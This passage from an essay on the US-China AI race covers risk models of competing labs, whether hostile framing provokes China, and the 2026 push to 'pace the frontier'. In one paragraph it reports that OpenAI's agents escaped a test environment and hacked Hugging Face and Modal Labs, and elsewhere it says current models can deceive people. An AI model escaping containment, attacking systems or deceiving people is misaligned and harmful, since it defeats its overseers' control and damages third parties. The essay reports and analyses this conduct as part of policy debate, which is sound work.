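For example, suppose enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. If the range of capability is no larger than the range of safety, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 56% to 72%. If the range of capability is five times as large, so that skill matters much more than recklessness, the same change cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%.

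Companies can test each other's released models, so the real contest is probably closer to the case where all competitors know each other's capabilities. That is a reason to want fewer competitors, but merging the American companies would bring back the coup risk that Davidson and colleagues describe.

In this model, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, the highest enmity and a capability range twice as large as the safety range, there is no risk if neither team knows any capabilities. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. A team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, so keeping everyone ignorant would not necessarily help.

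In this simple model, the race has one finish line and only the winner's safety matters. In an ongoing contest like the one Anthropic expects, a careless company in fourth place could still cause a disaster.

### Whether talk of a race provokes China

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he warns that an overwhelming American lead might look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort. Aschenbrenner also expects huge incentives to strike first. This is a serious problem for his plan, because the lead meant to allow time for caution might start a war before anyone could use that time.

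Hostile language may also make an agreement harder. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singapore newspaper, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He cites research that found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats. He would rather talk about what both sides stand to lose. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports chip controls, also rejects an aggressively adversarial framing.

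The importance of the wording can be overstated, since Chinese leaders would notice that they couldn't buy the best chips however Americans explained it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), asks what cooperation on safety would look like while America restricts China's access to computing power. The restrictions make it safer for America to slow down, but they also give China a reason to distrust an American offer to cooperate.

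### The argument over pacing in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, some of them senior executives, published the statement "Pacing the Frontier", Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

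The statement asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self improvement* that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the statement publicly. Altman, whose company had just been through the incident, said society might need time to prepare for some of the new capabilities.

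Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have done much with the extra time. He compares studying alignment in the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. But the more AI helps to build its successors, the less time researchers have to study the models.

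His plan has three steps. First, each company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access its employees have, much as some supervisors work inside banks. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. They would need government help because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. The third step is to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments that includes ways to check that they comply.

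The heads of several rival companies supported him. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to give evaluators similar access to OpenAI. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Musk wrote "Dario is right" without naming any policy he would support. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated support.

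Trump refused, calling the warnings a "hoax" and saying robots would not take over the world. He wrote that the only safeguard America needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, made nearly the opposite accusation, that Amodei wanted rules to protect established companies such as Anthropic from newer competitors.

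Sacks had a better point when he told worried companies to slow down on their own and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". OpenAI had already paused some of its training, and Anthropic's promise about evaluators didn't depend on anyone else. But if one company slows down alone, mostly a less careful one takes its place. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but still keep going for fear that the others won't slow down. They can't easily solve that problem without an agreement, which is why Amodei wants the government involved.

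Trump and Amodei both want America to stay ahead, and they disagree much less about China than about the danger of AI. Trump seems to think the risk of catastrophe is tiny, in which case slowing down would give up part of the lead for almost no benefit. That is close to the first row of the table, where even a fairly high opinion of a Chinese-led future wouldn't justify pacing. Amodei thinks the risk is large enough to be worth reducing, but he doesn't want American companies to slow down by more than their lead. Aschenbrenner agrees that the danger is serious, but he would build the lead first and leave most of the caution until later.

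### Beijing's response and the talks

Beijing saw Amodei's essay mainly as an attempt to hold China back. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and argued that excluding China from innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

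Unlike Trump, Chinese officials did not dismiss the danger. The head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. But a top security official also accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantage to hinder other countries, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). So the CCP may want safety rules but refuse any that keep China behind.

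After Trump and Xi met in September, America announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentioned this, according to Voice of America.

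If agents from one country attacked computers in the other, a channel for incidents could help each government find out quickly whether the attack was deliberate. The channel would not slow anyone's AI development.

People who want a real pacing agreement disagree about how to get one. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that America must therefore be ready to threaten it with "throttling". But China could also make threats, because Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by NDTV, points out that it can restrict exports of rare earths and that American data centres need many Chinese components.

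Graylin is more optimistic. In the CFR podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he calls it "complete BS" to believe that China won't slow down if America does. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* falls between the two. It finds international restraint much harder than domestic regulation but adds that political will might change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

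An agreement could be worth trying even if China might cheat. Suppose that if both sides kept it, the West would have a 90% chance of leading and the risk of catastrophe would be 15%. If China cheated, the West's chance would fall to 50% and the risk would be 20%. With v at 0.4, signing would be better than racing at a 30% risk if China were at least 41% likely to comply. With v at 0, the threshold would be 63%. The worse you expect a Chinese-led future to be, the more confident you need to be that inspectors could catch cheating before it gave China the lead.
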